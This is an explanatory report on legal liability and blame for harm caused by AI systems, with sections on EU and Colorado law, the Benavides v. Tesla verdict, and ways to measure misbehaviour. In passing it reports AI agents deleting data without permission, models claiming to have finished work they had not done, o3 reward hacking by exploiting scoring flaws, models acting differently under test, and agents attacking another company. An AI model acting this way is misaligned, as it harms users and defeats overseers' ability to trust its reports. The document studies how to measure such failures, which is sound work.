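An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame that people would otherwise give it. They taught 199 mock jurors in the US a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it acted carelessly, the harm probably would not have happened without that carelessness, and the harm was foreseeable.

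Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer begging for help, one of them with an AI tool. A scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband, who sends the money.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI system's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
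- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website. It deletes another business's records from the shared server without asking.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and divided the fault again, with a calculator showing how much each party would pay. One-third of participants, chosen at random, learned the rules of comparative fault and proportionate liability. The others learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence, in place of one of these.

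About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in 40% of judgments about the leaked novel and 37% about the deleted records, but only 16% about the fake kidnapping and 10% about the diet plan, where the deployer's product had not clearly contributed to the harm.

Three participants who judged the leaked novel began with the same division of fault: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways:

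| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first gave the AI's whole share of the blame to its deployer. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the deployer less than before, even though one of its products was no longer on the list.

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI to the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI (71 of 97) if the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, but in only 27% (26 of 95) if that share should be spread in proportion.

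The lower figure, 27%, is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because the higher one includes people who only scaled up their earlier answers. But the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so even the 27% may include people who changed their minds about the case for other reasons.

The movement towards the user fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, but here the victim sometimes absorbed the blame too.

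### What the shift costs a victim

Suppose a jury considering the deleted sales records would initially assign 30% of the fault to the AI, 50% to the company, 10% to the accountant and 10% to the client. Removing the AI leaves 70%, so dividing each remaining share by 0.7 brings the total back to 100%. The client's share rises to about 14%, and he recovers $85,714. If his share rises to 25% instead, he recovers $75,000.

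The table applies comparative fault. Its last column also assumes proportionate liability.

| Where the AI's 30 points go | Client | Company | Accountant | Client recovers if both can pay | Client recovers if the accountant cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 80% | 10% | $90,000 | $80,000 |
| In proportion | 14.3% | 71.4% | 14.3% | $85,714 | $71,429 |
| Half to the client | 25% | 60% | 15% | $75,000 | $60,000 |
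| All to the accountant | 10% | 50% | 40% | $90,000 | $50,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues propose making deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable when they fail to take reasonable care. In the last row, the client could then collect $90,000 from the company even if the accountant had no money. The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability but make exceptions for some environmental harms.

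This remedy would not restore money that a client loses because the jury raises his share of the fault. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame shifted only to the victim. The remedy could also be harsh on a small company, which might owe nearly the whole loss if it were 5% at fault and the user could not pay. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but think stronger incentives to prevent harm would justify it.

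Another worry is that jurors might invent fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the third phase, participants who had learned a rule with a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Together, the threshold rules raised the share of findings that favoured the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own.

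None of those who crossed a threshold gave money as the reason. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the share needed to make it liable for everything, assuming that the deployer might have promised to keep the novel safe, although the case described no such promise. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which let him keep his compensation, and otherwise repeated an earlier explanation.

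Real jurors may behave differently from the participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and did not hear from lawyers or discuss the case with other jurors. Every victim had also contributed to the loss, which probably made it easier to shift blame onto them than onto a blameless victim. The test of contributory negligence was particularly weak, because only 23% of the relevant judgments gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which a small change could save a claim.

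Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's observational study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put most of the fault on victims in states where doing so would bar compensation. Other differences between the states might explain this, but the finding is a reason not to assume that jurors ignore the consequences of their verdicts.

The experiment also connects legal fault to the Path Model of blame. Participants answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When these answers implied that one party deserved more blame than another, participants gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected by chance. Participants saw their earlier answers again, so they may have been trying to be consistent. But if jurors reason about fault much as people reason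 about everyday blame, their verdicts will share some of the same distortions.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and applies strict liability, so injured people must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless.

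Companies that share liability under the directive can be jointly and severally liable. A company also cannot reduce what it owes by pointing to a third party who contributed to the harm, though a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. Under these rules, the injured person's compensation should therefore not be reduced when blame shifts to another user, but it could be if blame shifts to them.

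The directive would not help the accountant's client, however. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent wiped a drive that held family photographs and sales records, the owner could claim for the photographs but not the records.

The directive makes evidence easier to obtain for losses that it does cover. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

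Another presumption could matter particularly for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the injured person only has to show that this is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. This reduces the advantage a developer gains from being the only party that understands its system or holds its test results.

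### Colorado's rules

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is narrower and covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Someone who suffers unlawful discrimination in such a decision can sue the developer or deployer under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the court must divide fault between them according to how much each contributed.

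The law assigns no separate share of fault to the AI system and creates no new way to put fault on the victim. It does not extend joint and several liability beyond existing law. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A company cannot use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other company (Holland & Knight, 2026).

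Suppose a bank rejects a loan application on an AI system's recommendation. Within 30 days, the bank must explain the decision and the system's role in it, and tell the applicant how to find out the names of the system and its developer. An applicant who would otherwise have blamed only the bank, or her own finances, might then consider whether the software was at fault. In the reporting formula, the notice could raise both the chance that she notices misbehaviour and the chance that she blames the system for it.

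Developers and deployers must also keep certain records for at least three years. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to give notices and keep records, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

Colorado's AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, 2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override it (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

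### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation, its share of total losses of about $129 million, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that McGee had already settled with the victims.

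The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so led McGee to believe it would prevent such mistakes. McGee testified that he felt the system had "failed him", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025). Jurors also saw recovered data showing that Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple. Tesla argued that this evidence was prejudicial and that the driver alone was to blame.

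The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

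Business and insurance groups also supported Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The victims had argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored their attention with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The groups replied that these features were not standard in 2019. They also argued that companies will stop adding safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

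Companies might well respond this way to large and unpredictable awards, though the groups' members would benefit from lower awards. But a driver-assistance feature can also create a risk if drivers trust it too much, and liability gives the manufacturer a reason to reduce that risk.

### Does liability bring faults to light?

Supporters of liability argue that it makes companies find faults. A company that must pay for harm saves money by discovering a defect before its customers do. If it doesn't look for defects, a jury may find it careless. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that no user has, such as test results and internal messages.

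Critics argue that liability discourages written records. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI agent deletes files without permission in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. If she writes a report and the company is slow to fix the fault, a client could use the report as evidence that the company knew about the danger, which would help the client prove negligence and win punitive damages. If she mentions the fault only in conversation, a court may never learn of it, but colleagues who could have fixed it may not hear about it either.

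This incentive should be weaker under strict liability, where a company owes compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. The report could still help to prove the defect. Under the EU directive, a court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, which could make companies hesitate to announce one. However, releasing a better version to fix a fault does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

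The directive's penalty for withholding evidence also applies only if the evidence exists. A company that never tested how often its agent deletes files has no test results to hand over. The presumption for technically complex cases may still help the injured person, but courts have not yet shown how they will apply it to AI.

Claimants also depend on courts to enforce their requests for evidence. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that, in a separate case, a family asked a Florida court to impose case-ending sanctions on Tesla. The family alleges that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests on the underside of its cars. The allegation does not concern AI, but an AI developer could resist requests for its safety tests in the same way.

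### Evidence from medicine

Hospitals have faced the same conflict for decades, and most US states have tried to ease it with apology laws. These stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, though many protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined eight years of malpractice claims from a large US insurer. Apology laws increased the chance of a lawsuit for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, and had no substantial effect for surgeons. One possible explanation is that patients can often see that an operation has gone wrong but may learn of a missed diagnosis only when the doctor apologises. They could then sue over the missed diagnosis even if the apology itself could not be used in court.

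Ho and Liu's earlier study, *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), was more favourable to apology laws. It found that they led to faster settlements and lower payments for the most serious injuries. Both studies measured claims rather than how often doctors admitted mistakes, so neither directly shows whether the laws increased disclosure.

Some hospitals go further and offer compensation along with the apology. The University of Michigan Health System began to investigate errors, tell patients about them and offer payment when it found itself at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. A later study compared four Massachusetts hospitals that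 had a similar programme with other hospitals, and found that the programme did not make their liability worse.

These results suggest that a company can admit mistakes without ruining itself if it investigates properly and offers to pay. Admitting a mistake may be riskier for an AI company, because one admission could prompt claims from thousands of customers who had the same problem without knowing it.

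Fear of lawsuits may also explain less of the reluctance to disclose errors than critics assume. Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the US and Canada, which have different malpractice systems, and found similar attitudes to disclosing errors. Embarrassment and professional culture could discourage disclosure under either system. Software engineers may feel some of the same reluctance, and changing liability rules would not remove it.

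### Protected reporting in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System shows how a regulator can encourage reports without giving up its power to punish. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have used it to report safety problems confidentially since 1976. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration, so people do not send their reports to the agency that could penalise them. NASA also removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

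The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for some violations that it discovers in other ways. To qualify, a pilot must have broken the rule unintentionally, filed a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

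The Aviation Safety Reporting System waives penalties for individuals but does not shield airlines from lawsuits by injured passengers. An AI regulator could offer similar protection to an engineer who reports a fault, or to a user who admits supervising an agent carelessly. Protecting a company would be harder. Blocking claims against AI companies might produce more reports, but it would prevent people harmed by their systems from seeking compensation from them.

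Like complaints, reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can reveal new problems but, as NASA warns, do not show how often those problems occur. Pilots also have more reason to report rule violations than other hazards, because reporting a violation can spare them a penalty.

### Cases the public never sees

Trials in US courts are usually public, but most claims end before trial. Settlements often require both sides to keep the terms secret. A defendant can pay a large sum without admitting fault, and outsiders may never learn what its records showed.

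The victims' lawyers in the Benavides case offered to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025). If Tesla had accepted, no jury would have divided the fault or seen the crash data. Many similar lawsuits against Tesla had been settled or dismissed before trial.

Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, keeps other disputes out of public view. Customers often agree to it by accepting a company's terms of service. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a man sued after Microsoft's AI-assisted search confused him with a convicted terrorist. The court paused the lawsuit for arbitration in October 2024, so any decision on his claim may remain private.

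Cases that reach a verdict are not a random sample of claims. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that both sides tend to settle when the result is easy to predict, which leaves the closer cases for trial. Suppose an AI company receives 100 claims, secretly settles the 90 strongest and wins eight of the ten that go to trial. The public would see eight wins and two losses, though the company had paid compensation in 92 cases.

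## Which measurements depend least on blame and trust?

A measurement depends little on blame and trust if events enter the count whether or not anybody minds them. Among published figures, crash rates for driverless cars come closest to this. Random samples of AI systems' logs could do the same for chatbots and agents. Four tests help to compare these measurements with complaints, ratings and the other signals:

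- Does someone have to feel wronged before the event enters the count? If so, the count will miss harm that people overlook or forgive.
- Does anyone know the exposure? Without the number of miles, conversations or tasks, a count can't become a rate.
- Can the company being measured shape the number, for example by choosing which cases to publish?
- Does the measurement cover real use, or only tests and unusual cases?

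### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver-assistance systems. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

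| Result of the crash | Driverless car | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage of more than $1,000 only | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
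| Damage of $1,000 or less only | Report by the 15th of the next month if the car hit another vehicle or object, or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

A company must report a crash even if nobody complains. The duty begins once it has "notice" of the crash from any source, including its own vehicles, a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to report. The rule should work better for driverless fleets, whose operators record nearly everything their cars do, than for privately owned cars with driver assistance, whose makers may hear of a crash only from the owner.

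The 2025 version loosened the rules in several ways. Previously, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Mondaq, and every company involved in a crash had to report it, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system if the only trigger was that the car had to be towed, a change Consumer Reports criticised. Because reports could fall without any change in the driving, anyone who compares counts from before and after June 2025 has to allow for the new rules.

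The reports also need a lot of cleaning. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, describes how its researchers cleaned those from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off or there was no real crash. That left 736 crashes on public roads, and they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. The old rules counted even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park as a crash.

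Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was involved in 89 of the crashes serious enough for a police report, Cruise in 50 and Zoox in 10. These figures can't show which company's cars were safest, because only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver. Zoox may have had fewer crashes because its cars drove more safely or because they drove less.

Because mileage data is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot measure crash rates. If junction crashes make up 10% of a company's crashes and 30% of human drivers', its cars may be unusually good at junctions or unusually bad at everything else.

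### Crashes per mile

Researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes in four areas with those of human drivers in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times of day. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer that caused a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

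Waymo's cars were involved in 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies about 79 injury crashes instead of about 438, or 0.6 per million miles instead of 3.4.

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment of blame. But they do depend on several choices Waymo made about the comparison. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes the study as the company's own research, though a journal's reviewers accepted it.

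The choice of human benchmark matters most. Compared with most people, Waymo's cars drive more late at night and in dense areas, where crashes are more common. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that human drivers with the same pattern of driving would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as average. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but it makes Waymo look better. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be between 69% and 75%.

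Human drivers don't report every crash, so comparisons with them need another adjustment. According to the running totals on Waymo's website, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate is based on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If all of them were reported, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower rather than 82% lower. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from city to city.

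IIHS, which does not work for Waymo, found a similar result. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This is useful support, but both studies relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage figures. If the company had overstated its mileage, both would overstate the cars' safety.

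Waymo says that even over 127 million miles, deaths are still too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above incident reports as evidence for comparisons, but warns that these studies are only as good as the match between the two groups' roads and driving conditions.

### Misbehaviour without a crash

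A car can misbehave often and still have a low crash rate. If a driverless car runs a red light and nobody is in the way, the crash count doesn't change. The count also includes crashes in which the car did nothing wrong, such as when a human driver runs into it while it is stopped at a red light.

Crash rates don't capture some dangerous misbehaviour. In July 2026, NHTSA told driverless-car companies to find ways to stop their vehicles from driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026). A patient might die because a car delayed an ambulance, and that death would not affect the crash rate.

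People blame a driver more after a collision than after a near miss. Crash rates avoid this problem, but they still omit near misses, so they measure harm better than they measure misbehaviour.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are another way to compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. In a liability claim, someone seeks compensation from the party responsible for a crash.

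| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 88% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 92% |

The size of the reduction in injury claims is uncertain because there were only two claims. A standard calculation for rare events, which treats the 26 expected claims as exact, gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 99% for the reduction. The interval for property damage is 78% to 95%.

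The study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar features, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. This partly answers an objection from CleanTechnica, which wants driverless cars compared with recent models rather than all cars on the road.

Swiss Re has its own reason to measure risk accurately, because insurers lose money when they misjudge it. But Waymo researchers co-wrote the study, and Waymo supplied the mileage data.

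Claims also depend on blame in a way that crash counts do not. Someone has to ask for compensation, and the insurer pays only if its customer is legally responsible. If a human driver hits a Waymo car from behind, the crash appears in Waymo's federal reports, but any claim should go to the human driver's insurer. A claims rate is therefore closer to a measure of fault, which is useful for studying bad driving. But a change in liability law could raise or lower the rate even if the cars drove exactly as before.

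People may also treat a company differently from another driver. They might be quicker to claim against a company that can afford to pay, or slower if they know its car recorded the crash from several angles. The study can't separate these effects from the quality of the driving.

### Random samples of logs

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents usually keep logs of what these systems do. If someone checks a random sample of these logs for misbehaviour, the share that contain it is an estimate of the rate in real use, and it doesn't depend on users noticing or complaining. The accountant's log would show her instruction to ask first and the agent's command to delete, even if she was happy with how tidy the folder was.

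If a reviewer judges every log correctly and finds 20 cases of misbehaviour in a sample of 10,000 tasks, the estimated rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%. If the same reviewer finds none in a sample of 3,000, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, because at that rate about 95% of such samples would contain at least one case.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported how often its models' answers were deceptive, which included claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. In a large set of conversations that OpenAI described as representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, it found deception in 2.1% of answers from the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. OpenAI chose the conversations, defined deception and did the checking, so outsiders had to take the numbers on trust. The study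 of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues also relied on data that only Anthropic could supply.

People can't read samples this large, so researchers use another AI model to classify the conversations. Its mistakes can badly distort the result when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain misbehaviour, and the classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,089 conversations, which makes the rate look like 1.1% instead of 0.1%. People can correct the estimate by reading random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations.

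A log can also lack the facts a reviewer needs. If an agent gives a client wrong tax advice, the reviewer has to know the tax rules to notice. Some business customers require AI companies to delete their logs, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers may leave no log with the developer. The sample then covers only some real use, perhaps the lower-stakes part.

Reading people's conversations also intrudes on their privacy. A regulator could reduce the intrusion by having the company remove names or by sending inspectors to read the logs on the company's premises. Who draws the sample would matter more than where it is read, because the company can't leave out its worst cases if the regulator picks the record numbers at random.

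### Tests, audits and investigations

Independent testing avoids the privacy problem because testers write the tasks themselves. They know how many times they ran each task, and nobody has to be harmed. But it is difficult to choose tasks that resemble real use.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the measured rate of cheating can depend on the choice of tasks. METR tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which the model got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. It found this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Ordinary users' tasks often have no score to exploit, so neither figure shows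 how often o3 cheats for them.

Models may also behave differently from how they would in real use if their input looks like a test. Companies can influence a test by deciding which version of a model outsiders may examine and for how long.

Auditors look at a company's records and procedures as well as its product. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforces a law on automated hiring tools. Employers that use these tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

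The city had relied largely on complaints to enforce the law, which was a weak method because a rejected applicant can't easily tell that software ranked her, let alone that the employer never published an audit of it. But the Comptroller's finding concerns missing paperwork, and a company that publishes its bias audit may still use a biased tool. A company that hires its own auditor may also be able to limit what the auditor examines.

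Investigations start from an event that somebody already knows about. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Five crashes can't show how often openpilot fails, but because all five involved stopped vehicles, investigators have a particular fault to look for. Similarly, METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face breach could explain how one group of agents came to attack another company, but not how many other agents had done something similar unnoticed.

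### Estimating events that nobody recorded

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many events both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch more later and count how many are marked.

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents involving AI agents and another lists 40, with 12 in common. The first database has caught 12 of the 40 incidents on the second, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of

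*60 × 40 / 12 = 200.*

The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the 12 matches. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 191, with a 95% confidence interval of about 118 to 265. If the analyst missed three of the matches because the databases described the same event differently, the simple formula would give 267 instead of 200.

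A more serious problem arises when both databases rely on the same news coverage. Suppose that 200 incidents happened but journalists wrote about only 80 of them. One database includes 60 of those 80 and the other includes 40. If the two selections are independent, about 30 incidents will appear in both (60 × 40 / 80), and the estimate will be 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. This is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it omits the 120 that journalists didn't cover.

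The estimate can also be too high. A database of court cases and a collection of programmers' posts might share few incidents because they cover different kinds of failure. If lists of 60 and 40 incidents had only four matches, the estimated total would be 600. The small overlap between the AI Incident Database and the posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected could have arisen this way, so it would be risky to estimate a total from it.

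Capture-recapture works best when one list is a random sample, because then an incident's chance of being on that list doesn't depend on whether a journalist or a user noticed it. The sample has to come from logs or some other complete record, so researchers still need the company's help.

Planted test cases measure how often people notice failures. Someone inserts known errors into ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

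An accounting firm could check how well its staff supervise an AI agent by planting errors in copies of its files. Suppose it plants 50 errors and the staff catch 20, or 40%. Over the same period, they also find 80 errors that the agent made. If they notice real errors as often as planted ones, the agent made about 200 errors (80 / 0.4), and the staff missed about 120.

The estimate is only accurate if real and planted errors are equally easy to spot. If staff catch 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the real ones, the agent made 400 errors, twice the estimate. The firm should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes that agents have made. It also has to remove every planted error before the work reaches a client.

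Regulators can test their own complaint systems in the same way. During the New York audit, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the agency that enforces the law. Even someone who had noticed a problem, blamed the employer and decided to complain would probably not have been counted in that agency's figures.

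### Combining complaints with sampled data

Complaints and ratings are still useful alongside these methods. Complaints can reveal rare, distinctive failures that a random sample would probably miss. If a failure happens once in every 100,000 tasks, a sample of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including one. Developers can also use ratings to quickly spot failures that are obvious to users.

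Sampling is better at showing which system misbehaves more often. In the earlier invented example, system A misbehaved in 2% of uses and system B in 1%, but B drew nearly five times as many complaints. A random sample of 10,000 uses of each would contain about 200 cases of misbehaviour for A and 100 for B. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 30, so the regulator would almost certainly rank the two systems correctly.

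The regulator could also estimate from the sample that each complaint represents about 1,000 cases of misbehaviour by system A but only about 100 by system B. If complaints about A then tripled after a critical news story, the regulator could draw another sample. A rate still at 2% would suggest that people had become more willing to complain, while a rate of 6% would suggest that the system had become worse.

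Ratings can help analysts choose which logs to read, as long as they correct for that selection when estimating the overall rate. Suppose users press thumbs-down in 1% of conversations, and reviewers find misbehaviour in 20% of those and in 1.8% of the others. The overall rate is about 2% (0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1.8%). An analyst who read equal numbers from each group and didn't weight the results by group size would report about 11%.

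Regulators will often have to act before they have samples like these. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators borrow methods from epidemiologists, who are used to patchy data. Experts would look at the counts together with whatever is known about exposure, delays and publicity. They would then decide which of six phases a type of incident is in, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", instead of estimating an exact rate.

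Abraham and colleagues tried this on driverless cars, where they could check the news-based data against California's compulsory crash reports and mileage records. The AI Incident Database held only 75 incidents involving such vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of the months had none. Incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. They concluded that statistical models could not reliably identify the phase from such data without experts' help.

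Exposure was much harder to measure for deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. No official body records how many people make them, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Bookmarks are a poor measure of exposure compared with miles driven, since one person may save a program and never run it while another makes thousands of fakes. A law requiring AI companies to publish the number of tasks their agents carry out would give regulators a much better denominator and reveal little about any customer.

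The table applies the four tests to each of the signals and methods.

| Signal or method | Must someone feel wronged? | Is exposure known? | Can the company shape the number? | Does it cover real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Yes | Rarely to outsiders | Yes, by how it treats unhappy customers | Yes, but only what users notice |
| Thumbs ratings | No, but the user has to react | To the company | Yes, by training its models to earn them | Yes |
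| Trust and satisfaction surveys | No, but they record opinions | Rarely | Yes, through apologies and publicity | Indirectly |
| Retention | No | To the company | Yes, for example by making it hard to leave | Yes, but it measures reliance |
| Staff reports to managers | No, but someone has to speak up | Sometimes | Yes, if it punishes people who report | Yes |
| Protected reports, as in aviation | No, but someone has to speak up | No | A little | Yes |
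| News-based databases | Often | No | Somewhat, by keeping failures quiet | Mostly newsworthy cases |
| Posts by users | Usually | No | A little | Yes, for people who post |
| Voluntary company disclosures | No | Sometimes | Yes, almost entirely | Partly; many cases come from tests |
| Securities filings | No | No | Yes, within the law | Only what matters to investors |
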